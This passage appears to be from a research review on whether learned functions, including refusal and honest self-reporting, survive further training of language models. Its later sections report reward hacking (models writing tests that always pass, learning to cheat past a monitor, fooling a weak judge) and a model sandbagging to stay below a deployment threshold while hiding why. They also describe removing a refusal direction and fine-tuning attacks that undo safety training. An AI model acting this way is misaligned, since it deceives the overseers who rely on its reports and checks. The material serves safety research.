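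The model relearned facts it had once known faster than it learned facts whose pairing it had never seen. Facts with a wrong answer had no such advantage, so practice with the question alone does not explain the result. But relearning took only about 18% fewer updates than learning completely new facts. The forgetting was also only partial, though the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for what the model still remembered, so some of the advantage was not visible in the model's answers.

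A network that can no longer perform a function at all can still relearn it faster than a network that never had it, even when the function has not survived intact. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them to another. After a switch from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, close to the model's 25.4% on scrambled audio. Models like this one relearned their first language 14% faster than models new to that language learned it.

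The traces were mainly in the lowest layers, which process basic sounds. Replacing those layers with ones from a model that had never learned the first language removed much of the advantage. So the model kept a useful foundation for German but still had to rebuild its ability to recognise German speech.

The choice of control also matters, because having learned any earlier language can help a model learn a new one. The model that started with German reached 80% accuracy on French in 30% fewer steps than one that started from scratch. Plantinga and colleagues therefore also compared relearning with models that had first learned a related language, and relearning still had an advantage.

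Training a model to match another model's outputs does not remove the effects of its earlier training. Zhou describes an experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that trained a once-capable model to behave like one that had never had the capability. The once-capable model still recovered the capability faster than the model it imitated acquired it. *Position* (2026), a paper on removing the influence of training data, recommends judging recovery against a model retrained without that data.

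A saving of 14% or 18% shows that earlier training left something useful in the weights, but it is much weaker evidence of an intact mechanism than the recovery of untaught facts in Zheng and colleagues' experiment or the return of counting after Jain and colleagues removed a few neurons.

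## Do experts and modules keep their specialities?

A function would be easiest to protect if training on other objectives could not change the weights it uses. Many large language models partly meet this condition, because they divide some of their weights into experts and use only a few experts for each token. Experts and other modules can develop clear specialities, but dividing a network into parts does not guarantee that they will. A specialised part can also stop working even if its own weights do not change.

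### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In a standard transformer, every token passes through the same MLP block in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many such blocks, called experts, and handles each token in three steps:

1. A small set of weights called the router gives each expert a score for the token.
2. The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores, where k is often between one and eight.
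3. Those experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores.

During training, a token's gradient reaches only the experts that processed it. If the cabinet sentences always go to experts 1 and 2, and Python code always goes to experts 3 and 4, a training step on Python leaves experts 1 and 2 almost untouched. (Some optimisers still shrink all weights slightly at every step.)

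Without any correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others get too little training to be useful. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because developers often put experts on different chips, and the idle chips have to wait for the busy ones. The most common remedy is a balancing loss. For E experts it is

E × Σ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and the sum runs over all the experts. With perfectly even use, the balancing loss is 1. If every token goes to the same expert with certainty, it is E. The training program multiplies this loss by a small weight and adds it to the language-modelling loss. Since fᵢ is a count and has no gradient, the balancing loss works by lowering the router's probabilities for busy experts.

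### When balancing opposes specialisation

Suppose a layer has two experts and sends each token to one of them. The router gives expert 1 a probability of 0.9 for every German token and expert 2 a probability of 0.9 for every Korean token, so each expert handles one language.

When the program calculates the balancing loss on a single German sequence, all the tokens in that sequence have gone to expert 1. The loss is 2 × (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) = 1.8, and the router can lower it by sending German tokens to expert 2. The loss on a Korean sequence likewise pushes Korean tokens towards expert 1. If the balancing loss has enough weight, both experts end up handling both languages.

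Now suppose the program calculates the balancing loss on a batch that is half German and half Korean. Each expert receives half the tokens and has an average probability of 0.5, so the loss is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1. Moving probability from one expert to the other doesn't change the loss, because both receive the same number of tokens. The balancing loss therefore doesn't penalise the experts for specialising.

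Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, described the balancing loss as a source of "interference gradients" that conflict with language modelling. They replaced it with a bias for each expert, which the layer adds to the expert's score when choosing the top k experts. After each batch, the program lowers the bias by 0.001 for every expert that received more tokens than average and raises it by 0.001 for the others. The bias affects which experts process a token but not how much their outputs count, and it produces no gradient.

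| Wang and colleagues' results | Balancing loss | Routing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, 1 billion parameters | 9.56 | 9.50 |
| Perplexity, 3 billion parameters | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Extra load on the busiest expert, 1 billion | 72% | 4% |
| Extra load on the busiest expert, 3 billion | 52% | 4% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Each improvement lowers the loss by only about 0.006. The improvements may not come from removing the interference gradients, because Wang and colleagues defined the balancing loss over one sequence but updated the biases using whole batches. This difference between sequences and batches is the one that matters in the German and Korean example.

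### A test with known specialities

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) separated these factors. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean. Each model had a single MoE layer with 32 experts and sent each token to four of them, so every language could have four experts of its own.

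To test whether that arrangement would help the model, they built a reference router. They trained a classifier to guess the language from one token at a time, then restricted the half of the tokens with the most confident guesses to their language's four experts. The model was free to route the rest, such as digits and punctuation. This model reached a lower loss than any model that learned all its routing. Restricting every token to its language's experts gave the worst loss, so shared experts handle some tokens better.

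They then trained models in 98 configurations, varying the balancing method, its strength and its scope, meaning the number of sequences over which it balances. They scored each model on two measures:

- Purity is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts. They counted only the tokens that the classifier could place confidently.
- Utilisation is the sum over experts of the smaller of fᵢ and 1/E. If two experts receive 70% and 30% of the tokens, it is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

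When the balancing loss covered one sequence at a time, changing its strength traded purity against utilisation almost linearly. A larger scope allowed more of both, and models that combined the two better also had a lower loss (rank correlation −0.80). At a large enough scope, the balancing loss, the routing bias and two other methods all worked well. This supports the view that scope explains much of the advantage Wang and colleagues found.

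A limit on how many tokens an expert may process can cancel the benefit. Some training programs skip the expert computation for tokens above the limit. When Falke and colleagues imposed such limits, purity fell. The lowest loss came from strong balancing over few sequences, because that avoided skipping tokens.

Falke and colleagues also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilisation was always about 0.96, but balancing over more sequences gave a lower loss, especially on mathematics and scientific papers. They attribute this to better specialisation, which is plausible, but they inferred it from the loss because measuring purity requires the testbed's language labels.

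Purity only shows which experts receive which tokens, so two experts could receive different languages and still carry out the same computation. Languages with different scripts are also unusually easy to separate. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of a model's internal signals, which need not match human categories unless training explicitly encourages it. Experts could therefore be highly specialised without any of them specialising in subject-verb agreement, or in any other function that developers want to protect.

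Purity also varied with depth. In an eight-layer version of the testbed, it was low in the first MoE layer under every setting and very high in the last. A developer who checked only one layer could easily misjudge the whole model.

### Do extra losses for specialisation help?

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, argue that balancing does more harm during fine-tuning, when the data are narrower. If nearly all tokens are about mathematics, even a large batch gives the router few distinct domains to separate. They kept the balancing loss and added two others. An orthogonality loss penalises experts for producing similar outputs for the same token, and a variance loss rewards the router for giving each expert scores that vary widely across tokens.

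They fine-tuned three models of about 16 billion parameters on 6,000 examples for each of 11 benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy over the benchmarks. The middle column shows the best of three alternative methods, including the routing bias.

| Average accuracy, % | Balancing loss only | Best alternative | With both added losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 24.8 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
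| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 34.5 | 36.4 | 39.5 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 44.3 | 45.2 | 48.7 |

The added losses also reduced the overlap between the experts' tokens by up to 45% and left the balance between experts about the same. The gains are sizeable, but they are on the tasks the models were being trained to do. The experiment did not test whether sharper specialities protect older functions.

It is also unclear whether the balancing loss caused the overlap. Guo and colleagues conclude that it did. But according to the figures in their text, models trained with the balancing loss alone had more clearly separated groups of tokens and more varied routing scores than models trained without any of the three losses, so either the figures or the conclusion must be wrong.

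Other results suggest that balancing usually does little harm. OLMoE, an open MoE model with seven billion parameters, trained better with a balancing loss than without one. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion parameters and found that balancing settings made little difference within a reasonable range, with two exceptions. A very weak balancing loss with no routing bias did worst at every model size. A routing bias also made a difference in models with several hundred experts, probably because steps of 0.001 were too coarse.

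Li and colleagues varied the strength of balancing but not its scope, and they measured loss rather than specialisation, so their results are compatible with those of Falke and colleagues. When Falke and colleagues trained their 98 small models on ordinary text, the correlation between loss and the combination of purity and utilisation shrank to −0.28. Loss on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to specialisation in small models. Both groups agree that skipping tokens is harmful.

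### When do separate modules develop separate functions?

An MoE router can send similar tokens to the same expert, but many modular networks have no router. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) studied whether the structure of such a network is enough to make its modules specialise.

The network had two modules, each of which received a picture of a different digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore specialise in recognising its own digit and send the other module only a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

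They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed. A standard measure of structural modularity, Q, is then

Q = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p)

The modularity measure Q is 0 when the modules are fully connected and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between them disappear. With 25 neurons per module and p = 0.11, there are about 70 connections in each direction and Q is 0.4. Most people would call that network highly modular, but its modules specialised only weakly. Strong specialisation appeared only when very few connections remained.

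Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by probing a module for each digit, by ablating a module, and by checking how much a module's signals changed when only one digit changed. All three measures rose steeply near the maximum of Q.

The measures agreed only on the overall trend. In an earlier version with 100 neurons per module, reported in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), one of the measures used learned weight masks. It indicated some specialisation even in densely connected networks, and much more once p fell below about 0.11. The other two measures did not begin to rise until p was below 0.01. For p between those values, a researcher could report partial specialisation or almost none, depending on the measure.

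Three other conditions affected specialisation in the 2025 experiments:

- **Inputs.** Modules specialised much less when both of them saw both digits. They also specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one digit then helped to predict the other.
- **Resources.** Smaller modules and fewer connections led to more specialisation. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised at about the size where one module could no longer recognise both.
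- **Outputs.** A shared output layer encouraged specialisation. When each module had its own output and the more confident one decided, a single module often made all the decisions and learned both digits.

A larger network is more likely to learn and keep a rarely trained function, but these results suggest that it is under less pressure to keep that function in one place. The experiments show when specialities form, but they don't show whether specialities last, because Béna and Goodman did not train the networks on a second task afterwards. The networks were also tiny.

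Specialisation also changed within a single run of a trained network. The network processed each pair of digits over several time steps. When the modules had many connections, their specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. Measuring the same module a step earlier or later could therefore give a different result.

### Choosing where a network learns

Gradient routing lets developers decide which examples update which weights, so they don't have to wait for specialities to emerge. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024), mainly as a way to put unwanted abilities in a known part of a network and then delete that part.

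Every part of the network contributes to its output as usual. During backpropagation, the program multiplies the gradient at chosen places by a mask that depends on the example. A mask of 1 lets the gradient through and a mask of 0 blocks it.

In a simple case, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the pictures from them. They sent the gradients for the digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and the gradients for 5–9 to the other half, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a new decoder on only the 5–9 half. It could reconstruct 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for every picture of 0–4, so the 5–9 half contained little information about 0–4.

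They also trained a 28-million-parameter language model on children's stories, sending gradients from stories about forests and trees to extra neurons that they later deleted. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. When they labelled all of them, leaving them out was the most robust method.

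Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage when labels are incomplete to an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds features in the extra neurons. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled forest stories and help to predict them, so the rest of the network has less to learn. The results of a rival method fit this explanation. That method gave labelled forest stories their own expert, which was inactive on all other stories, including unlabelled forest stories. Deleting that expert removed the ability only when every forest story had a label.

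Cloud and colleagues found that performance on other stories got worse as they routed more data. The separation can also be very imperfect. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they sent the gradients for 20 words related to virology to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on text about dangerous biology (by 1.69).

Most of the damage to ordinary text was easy to repair. After 32 steps of training on ordinary text and a brief attempt to restore the virology with two documents, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on the biology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. So the neurons held something specific to virology, but the rest of the model had also come to depend on them.

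### Larger tests of gradient routing

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports more direct evidence of absorption, using an improved version of the method. Unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject mostly updated the weights reserved for that subject. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave several kinds of dangerous knowledge their own modules, which a developer can switch on or off for different users. They found evidence, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, that switching off a module has roughly the same effect as leaving its data out of training.

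Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in ways its developers did not intend. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve arithmetic puzzles and write a test for each solution. It could cheat by writing a test that always passed, or by removing the check that it had used each number once. A monitor detected only the tests that always passed.

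Ward and colleagues froze the original model and added two small sets of new weights, a "forget" adapter and a "retain" adapter. They updated only the forget adapter on answers that the monitor flagged, and both adapters on all other answers. They also trained the retain adapter alone on ordinary programming problems. After training, they removed the forget adapter.

With both adapters on, the model cheated on up to 38% of the puzzles. With the forget adapter removed, it hardly cheated and solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than before training. When both adapters were trained on every answer and one was then removed, the model still cheated on about 22%, so the routing caused most of the effect. Penalising the flagged answers instead taught the model to cheat in a way the monitor missed, on about 26% of the puzzles.

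This experiment provides little evidence about absorption, because the undetected kinds of cheating never became common during training with the two adapters. The model was already earning its reward by the detectable method and had little to gain from another. In smaller experiments where undetected cheating did occur, Ward and colleagues found that gradients separated less strongly between the adapters than in *Beyond Data Filtering*.

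The method can also discard part of the skill that developers want, because answers that the monitor doesn't flag update both adapters, and whatever only the forget adapter learns is lost when developers remove it. Models trained this way often did worse on the intended task than models trained with a penalty. When Ward and colleagues left out the separate training of the retain adapter, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six toy environments.

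### When the weights survive but the function fails

None of these gradient routing experiments tested whether the method protects an old function from a new objective. The same masks could protect it by blocking the new objective's gradient from the old function's weights, which amounts to freezing those weights.

A frozen expert can still receive different tokens if the router changes. *SAME* (2026) trained an MoE model on a series of image-and-text tasks. In one test, the researchers froze the experts and the internal signals for the first task, so only the router could change. The router's choices for that task hardly changed (their overlap fell from 0.933 to 0.927), but accuracy dropped by up to 2.1%.

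Routing can change much more in ordinary fine-tuning. *AME-TS* (2026), a study of forecasting models, measured how consistently a standard MoE model assigned inputs to experts, and the score fell from about 0.73 to 0.40. Routing was much more stable in models whose routers had been guided during pretraining to follow recognisable patterns in the data, and it stayed mostly stable even when fine-tuning did not include that guidance.

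An expert's inputs can change even if the routing stays the same, because all tokens pass through the same attention layers. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) identifies this sharing as a cause of forgetting. Suppose a frozen expert detects plural subjects by multiplying two incoming signals by the weights (1, 0) and adding the results. Before training on code, a plural subject produces the signals (2, 0), so the expert outputs 2. If training changes the attention layers so that a plural subject produces (0, 2), the expert outputs 0. It no longer detects plurals, even though its inputs still contain the information.

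Researchers can distinguish these failures by intervening on the fine-tuned model. If sending tokens to their original experts restores the function, the router caused the failure. If rerouting doesn't restore it but giving the expert its old inputs does, the damage happened earlier in the network.

Freezing the whole original model and training only adapters gives a stronger guarantee, because removing the adapters restores the original model exactly. But an active adapter changes the signals that later frozen layers receive, so a function that depends on those layers can still fail.

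## Do refusal and honest self-reporting survive training for other goals?

Training a language model for another goal often weakens its refusals, but a small repair can restore most of them. If training rewards honesty separately, honest self-reporting can improve even while the model's other behaviour gets worse. It can deteriorate if training penalises the model's admissions.

### Refusal after reasoning training

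Qi (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that training a model on a few examples designed to undo its safety training could break it. Ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safety training, though less. Later researchers asked why this happens and whether the refusal mechanism survives.

Li, Si and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that further training masks the safety mechanism without removing it. They mainly studied reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. These included R1-8B and R1-7B, which are Llama and Qwen models trained on long solutions like those of DeepSeek's R1.

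Li and colleagues first changed only the prompt. R1-8B gave harmful answers to 29% of the requests in the AdvBench test set. Adding a few demonstrations of safe behaviour to the prompt cut this to 1%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 88% to 77%. On a second test set, JailbreakBench, the same prompt reduced harmful answers only from 33% to 17%.

The trade-off suggested that reasoning was suppressing refusal, so they pruned neurons that reasoning used. They scored each neuron by the size of its weights times the strength of its incoming signals, once on reasoning problems and once on safety examples. They then pruned those in the top 40% for reasoning but not in the top 30% for safety. Both models became clearly safer, while pruning a random 20% made no difference. This control is weaker than it looks, because random pruning could remove neurons that refusal needs, while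 the targeted pruning largely spared them.

Their repair, SafeReAct, trains small adapters on every fifth layer for 300 steps. On harmful requests, the adapters are trained to reproduce the internal signals of the pruned model, which also receives a reminder not to write anything harmful. On reasoning problems, they are trained to leave the signals unchanged. The table shows results before and after the repair. XSTest is a third set of safety questions.

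| Model | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Harmful answers, XSTest | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 33% → 0% | 8% → 2% | 88% → 87% |
| R1-7B | 45% → 1% | 27% → 5% | 92% → 91% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% → 0% | 19% → 4% | 93% → 91% |
| R1-14B | 23% → 0% | 8% → 2% | 94% → 94% |

XSTest is the fairest of the three tests because Li and colleagues had used JailbreakBench to decide how much to prune and AdvBench to build their safety examples. The repair also worked on a medical model, where harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 66% to 6% and accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 77% to 74%. The repaired reasoning models refused at most 4% of harmless requests.

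Because the repair took so little training, it is good evidence that the models still had most of what refusal requires. It is weaker evidence that an original refusal mechanism had survived, because the R1 models, according to Li and colleagues, did not start from safety-trained ones. OpenThinker-7B is a better test of survival, since it came from a Qwen model that had already learned to refuse. The evidence still lacks a control that applies the same 300 steps to a model that had never learned to refuse. If they worked as well on that model, the adapters would be adding refusal as much as uncovering it.

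### Truthfulness carries over better than refusal

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models, which have learned only to predict text, with two later versions of the same models. One went through SFT, and the other, the instruct model, went through the developer's full post-training.

They found a direction for truthfulness by subtracting a layer's average signals over false statements from its average over true ones. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, this direction was very similar in all three versions. They then used the base model's direction to classify statements from the instruct model's signals. Across six datasets, it was never more than 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the instruct model's own direction, and on three of them it was more accurate.

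They found a direction for refusal in the same way, using harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction to a model's signals should make it refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones. The table shows the results for the instruct model.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
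|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction barely affected refusal in the instruct model. Adding it to the SFT model made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing it had no effect.

The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, and post-training taught these models to refuse reliably, so the result doesn't test whether refusal survives. The base model did already represent truthfulness, and the result shows that this internal signal survives. It doesn't show that the models' honesty survives, because a model can represent a statement as false and still assert it.

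### The training method changes the circuit

How a developer teaches refusal affects which components carry it out. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach three base models to refuse: SFT, SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Both SFT methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, whereas ORPO used a differently assembled set of 11,179 prompts.

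In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of attacks in the StrongREJECT test that got a harmful answer, and the second is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
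| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues then used activation patching to measure how much each component contributed to refusal. In Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from one late-layer attention head, which worked against refusal. After SFT with reasoning, the last MLP block dominated, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, both SFT and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly over the components tested. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated regardless of the training method.

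Some of these differences may be noise. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the rankings of components in the Gemma model trained with ORPO correlated at only 0.39 between samples. Two runs of that model also gave different decisions on 18 of 256 harmless prompts, even with settings meant to make the output repeatable.

They also tried to strengthen refusal by steering, which means adding the refusal direction to the model's internal signals as it runs. In the Llama model trained with SFT, moderate steering cut accuracy on general knowledge questions from 35.5% to 16.5%, and stronger steering cut it to zero. In the Gemma model trained the same way, accuracy stayed between 53% and 55%. Refusal and general knowledge seem much more entangled in the Llama model than in the Gemma model. This could affect how well refusal withstands later training, but Nguyen and colleagues did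 not fine-tune their models again to test this.

### Is refusal lost in the same way as other skills?

Refusal is a learned function stored in shared weights, so later training might damage it as it damages mathematics or agreement. If so, methods developed to prevent forgetting should protect refusal too. The best-known evidence for this view comes from *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), which measured the cosine between the gradient of a customer's fine-tuning data and the gradient of a safety loss.

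| Share of harmful examples in the data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The conflict grows with the share of harmful examples, which is expected because those examples train the model to do what refusal training taught it not to do. With only harmless data, where any damage to refusal would be a side effect, the cosine was slightly positive, which indicates no conflict. The measurement therefore helps to explain deliberate attacks on refusal but not the accidental weakening that Qi reported.

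Yi and colleagues built a defence, SafeGrad, on this diagnosis. Whenever the customer's gradient conflicts with the gradient from a small set of safety examples, SafeGrad applies PCGrad's projection to the customer's gradient only. The safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model's word probabilities, so the fine-tuned model learns to keep its earlier response to each harmful request.

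The test of SafeGrad used Gemma 3 4B with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful, and 100 safety examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 49.4% of test requests on average. Mixing the safety examples into the data reduced this to 22.8%, and SafeGrad reduced it to 4.0%. Accuracy on the customer's task, judging whether film reviews were positive, was 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 93.7% with SafeGrad.

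It is less clear that removing the conflict caused the improvement. If the two gradients were equally long and had a cosine of −0.05, their plain sum would still make 95% as much first-order progress on the safety loss as the safety gradient alone. The customer's gradient would have to be more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient to reverse that progress. This could happen, because the safety gradient is small while the model still refuses, but the cosine alone does not show that it did.

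SafeGrad's harmful-answer rate depended heavily on the safety loss. With ten safety examples, the rate was 4.6% using the KL loss and 31.5% using SFT on refusals. Yi and colleagues kept the projection when they varied the loss, so the KL loss might have provided most of the safety benefit without the projection. SafeGrad also used almost four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning.

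There are still several possible explanations for why training on harmless data weakens refusal. The curvature that Springer and colleagues analysed could turn an initially harmless update towards the directions refusal depends on. Training may also raise the probability of compliance everywhere, including on harmful requests, because almost every answer in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset complies with the request. This would resemble the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found in factual recall. It would also fit the evidence that refusal can recover quickly, as when Zheng and colleagues restored a chat model's refusals with ten examples.

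### A smooth decline behind an abrupt failure

In a toy experiment from June 2026, a small transformer learned an ordinary skill and an artificial refusal rule, then trained only on an unrelated task. In three nearly identical runs, refusal failed after 210, 300 and 2,000 steps.

The refusal margin, the model's score for refusing minus its score for complying, was much more regular. It started at about 10 and fell smoothly in all three runs, halving every 40 to 150 steps. Small differences can greatly change when such a margin reaches zero. For example, a margin that starts at 10 and halves every 100 steps is about 0.6 after 400 steps and then falls very slowly. A disturbance of that size could end refusal at once, but without one the model could keep refusing for a long time.

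An automatic monitor of the model's internal signals and gradients raised an alarm at step 60 in every run. This was before refusal failed but too late for the ordinary skill, whose accuracy had dropped below 90% within 20 steps. The refusal rule may have lasted longer because its gradient was smaller, about 0.0002 compared with 0.06 for the ordinary skill.

The experiment supports the idea that training on unrelated data can erode refusal without any harmful examples. But it used one tiny model, one artificial rule and three runs, and the experimenter noticed the smooth decline only after seeing the results. Refusal and the ordinary skill also responded differently when the new task used a separate vocabulary. Refusal failed in only one of three runs, while the ordinary skill deteriorated as quickly as before.

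Another objection is that refusal may depend on unusually few parts of the network. Nguyen and colleagues review studies that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to about 50 attention heads, attributed over 90% of the causal effect to 5% of neurons, and bypassed refusal by changing a single neuron. They also cite evidence that a few words at the start of an answer can get past a model's defences. A function that depends on so few parts could fail after a change that would barely affect the model's mathematical ability.

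Concentration in a few neurons would make refusal more fragile, but refusal could still be lost in the same way as other skills. Those neurons could simply be where the loss curves sharply. The even spread in Gemma also suggests that refusal is not concentrated in every model, and a neuron that can block refusal does not necessarily carry it out. Refusal is plausibly lost like any other skill during harmless fine-tuning, but nobody has tested this properly on a full-sized model by comparing refusal with an ordinary skill of similar size and sensitivity.

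### Methods for keeping alignment during task training

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways of training a model on a task without changing its wider behaviour:

- mixing in examples of good behaviour, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities on those examples
- a penalty for changing the model's internal signals on them
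- removing the part of each task gradient that lies along the alignment gradient
- Safe LoRA, which restricts the update to directions associated with safety training
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of good and bad answers
- O-LoRA, a method against forgetting that learns each task in a separate set of directions

In the first test, they trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice, which also tends to make a model behave badly on other subjects. They tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine using about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Mixing in the examples did not help. Giving them more weight preserved good behaviour, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs, but no method avoided the trade-off.

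In the second test, Gemma 2B was trained on greatest common divisor problems. Some examples included a proposed answer for the model to confirm, and this answer was always correct. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. Gradient projection gave the best result here, and the KL penalty was also promising, but results varied widely across six runs.

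Azarbal and colleagues measured general good behaviour and false agreement rather than refusal, so the ranking might differ for refusal. The false agreement also looks like a new habit that spread from the training data, not the loss of an old function. Still, the success of the KL penalty supports the suspicion that much of SafeGrad's benefit comes from its loss function. The penalty may work well because it trains the model to keep its own answers, whereas mixed-in examples may train it to imitate someone else's.

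The choice of examples mattered too. In a simpler experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model a rule that assigned colours to points, depending on a trigger word. They then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data restored accuracy on that word but usually did little for the rest of its category. A developer who tested refusal only on the requests used to protect it could therefore see a perfect score even if the model had stopped refusing other requests.

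### Can early training leave a lasting disposition?

Some researchers hope to make good behaviour more durable by teaching it before the model learns to reason. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this on a model similar in size to o4-mini. After pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose a good action when they had the chance to misbehave. A second copy trained on documents in which the AI chose the bad action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

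The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar situations, even after RL. The effect was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook. In realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained without such documents. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the three copies had similar average scores.

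OpenAI also found that scores improved during RL on every conversation test except the one about blackmail. The copies may have scored alike because the documents never affected behaviour in such conversations, rather than because RL erased a difference. Checking this would require giving each copy the same conversation tests before and after the reasoning stage.

### Confessions

Self-reporting poses a different problem, because a model that breaks a rule may earn more reward by hiding the violation. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive. After answering, the model receives a further message requesting a report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

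A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That reward applies only to the confession, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. In a simple RL algorithm such as REINFORCE, the update would be proportional to

R_answer ∇log P(answer) + R_confession ∇log P(confession, given the answer)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. A model that cheats and admits it can collect both rewards. But both gradients change the same network, so training on answers can still affect confessions as a side effect, and the reverse.

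OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it failed to admit is higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those with no violation. If the model broke an instruction in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion about the instructions or to mistakes the model had not noticed.

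The most relevant experiment used a weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the judge. As training continued, the weak judge's scores for the answers rose while a stronger judge's scores fell. Yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

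*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the relative difficulty of lying. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating gets more reward on average. If a false confession would also fool its judge half the time, a true one gets more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. The judge is likely to do so, because the model can point out how it cheated. The argument is weaker for misbehaviour that is hard to demonstrate, such as a hidden motive.

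Results from a newer round of confession training fit this limit. Training generally made the model more likely to say that its misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where its confessions seemed to get worse. In this test, the model had read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the failures that Barak and colleagues inspected, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

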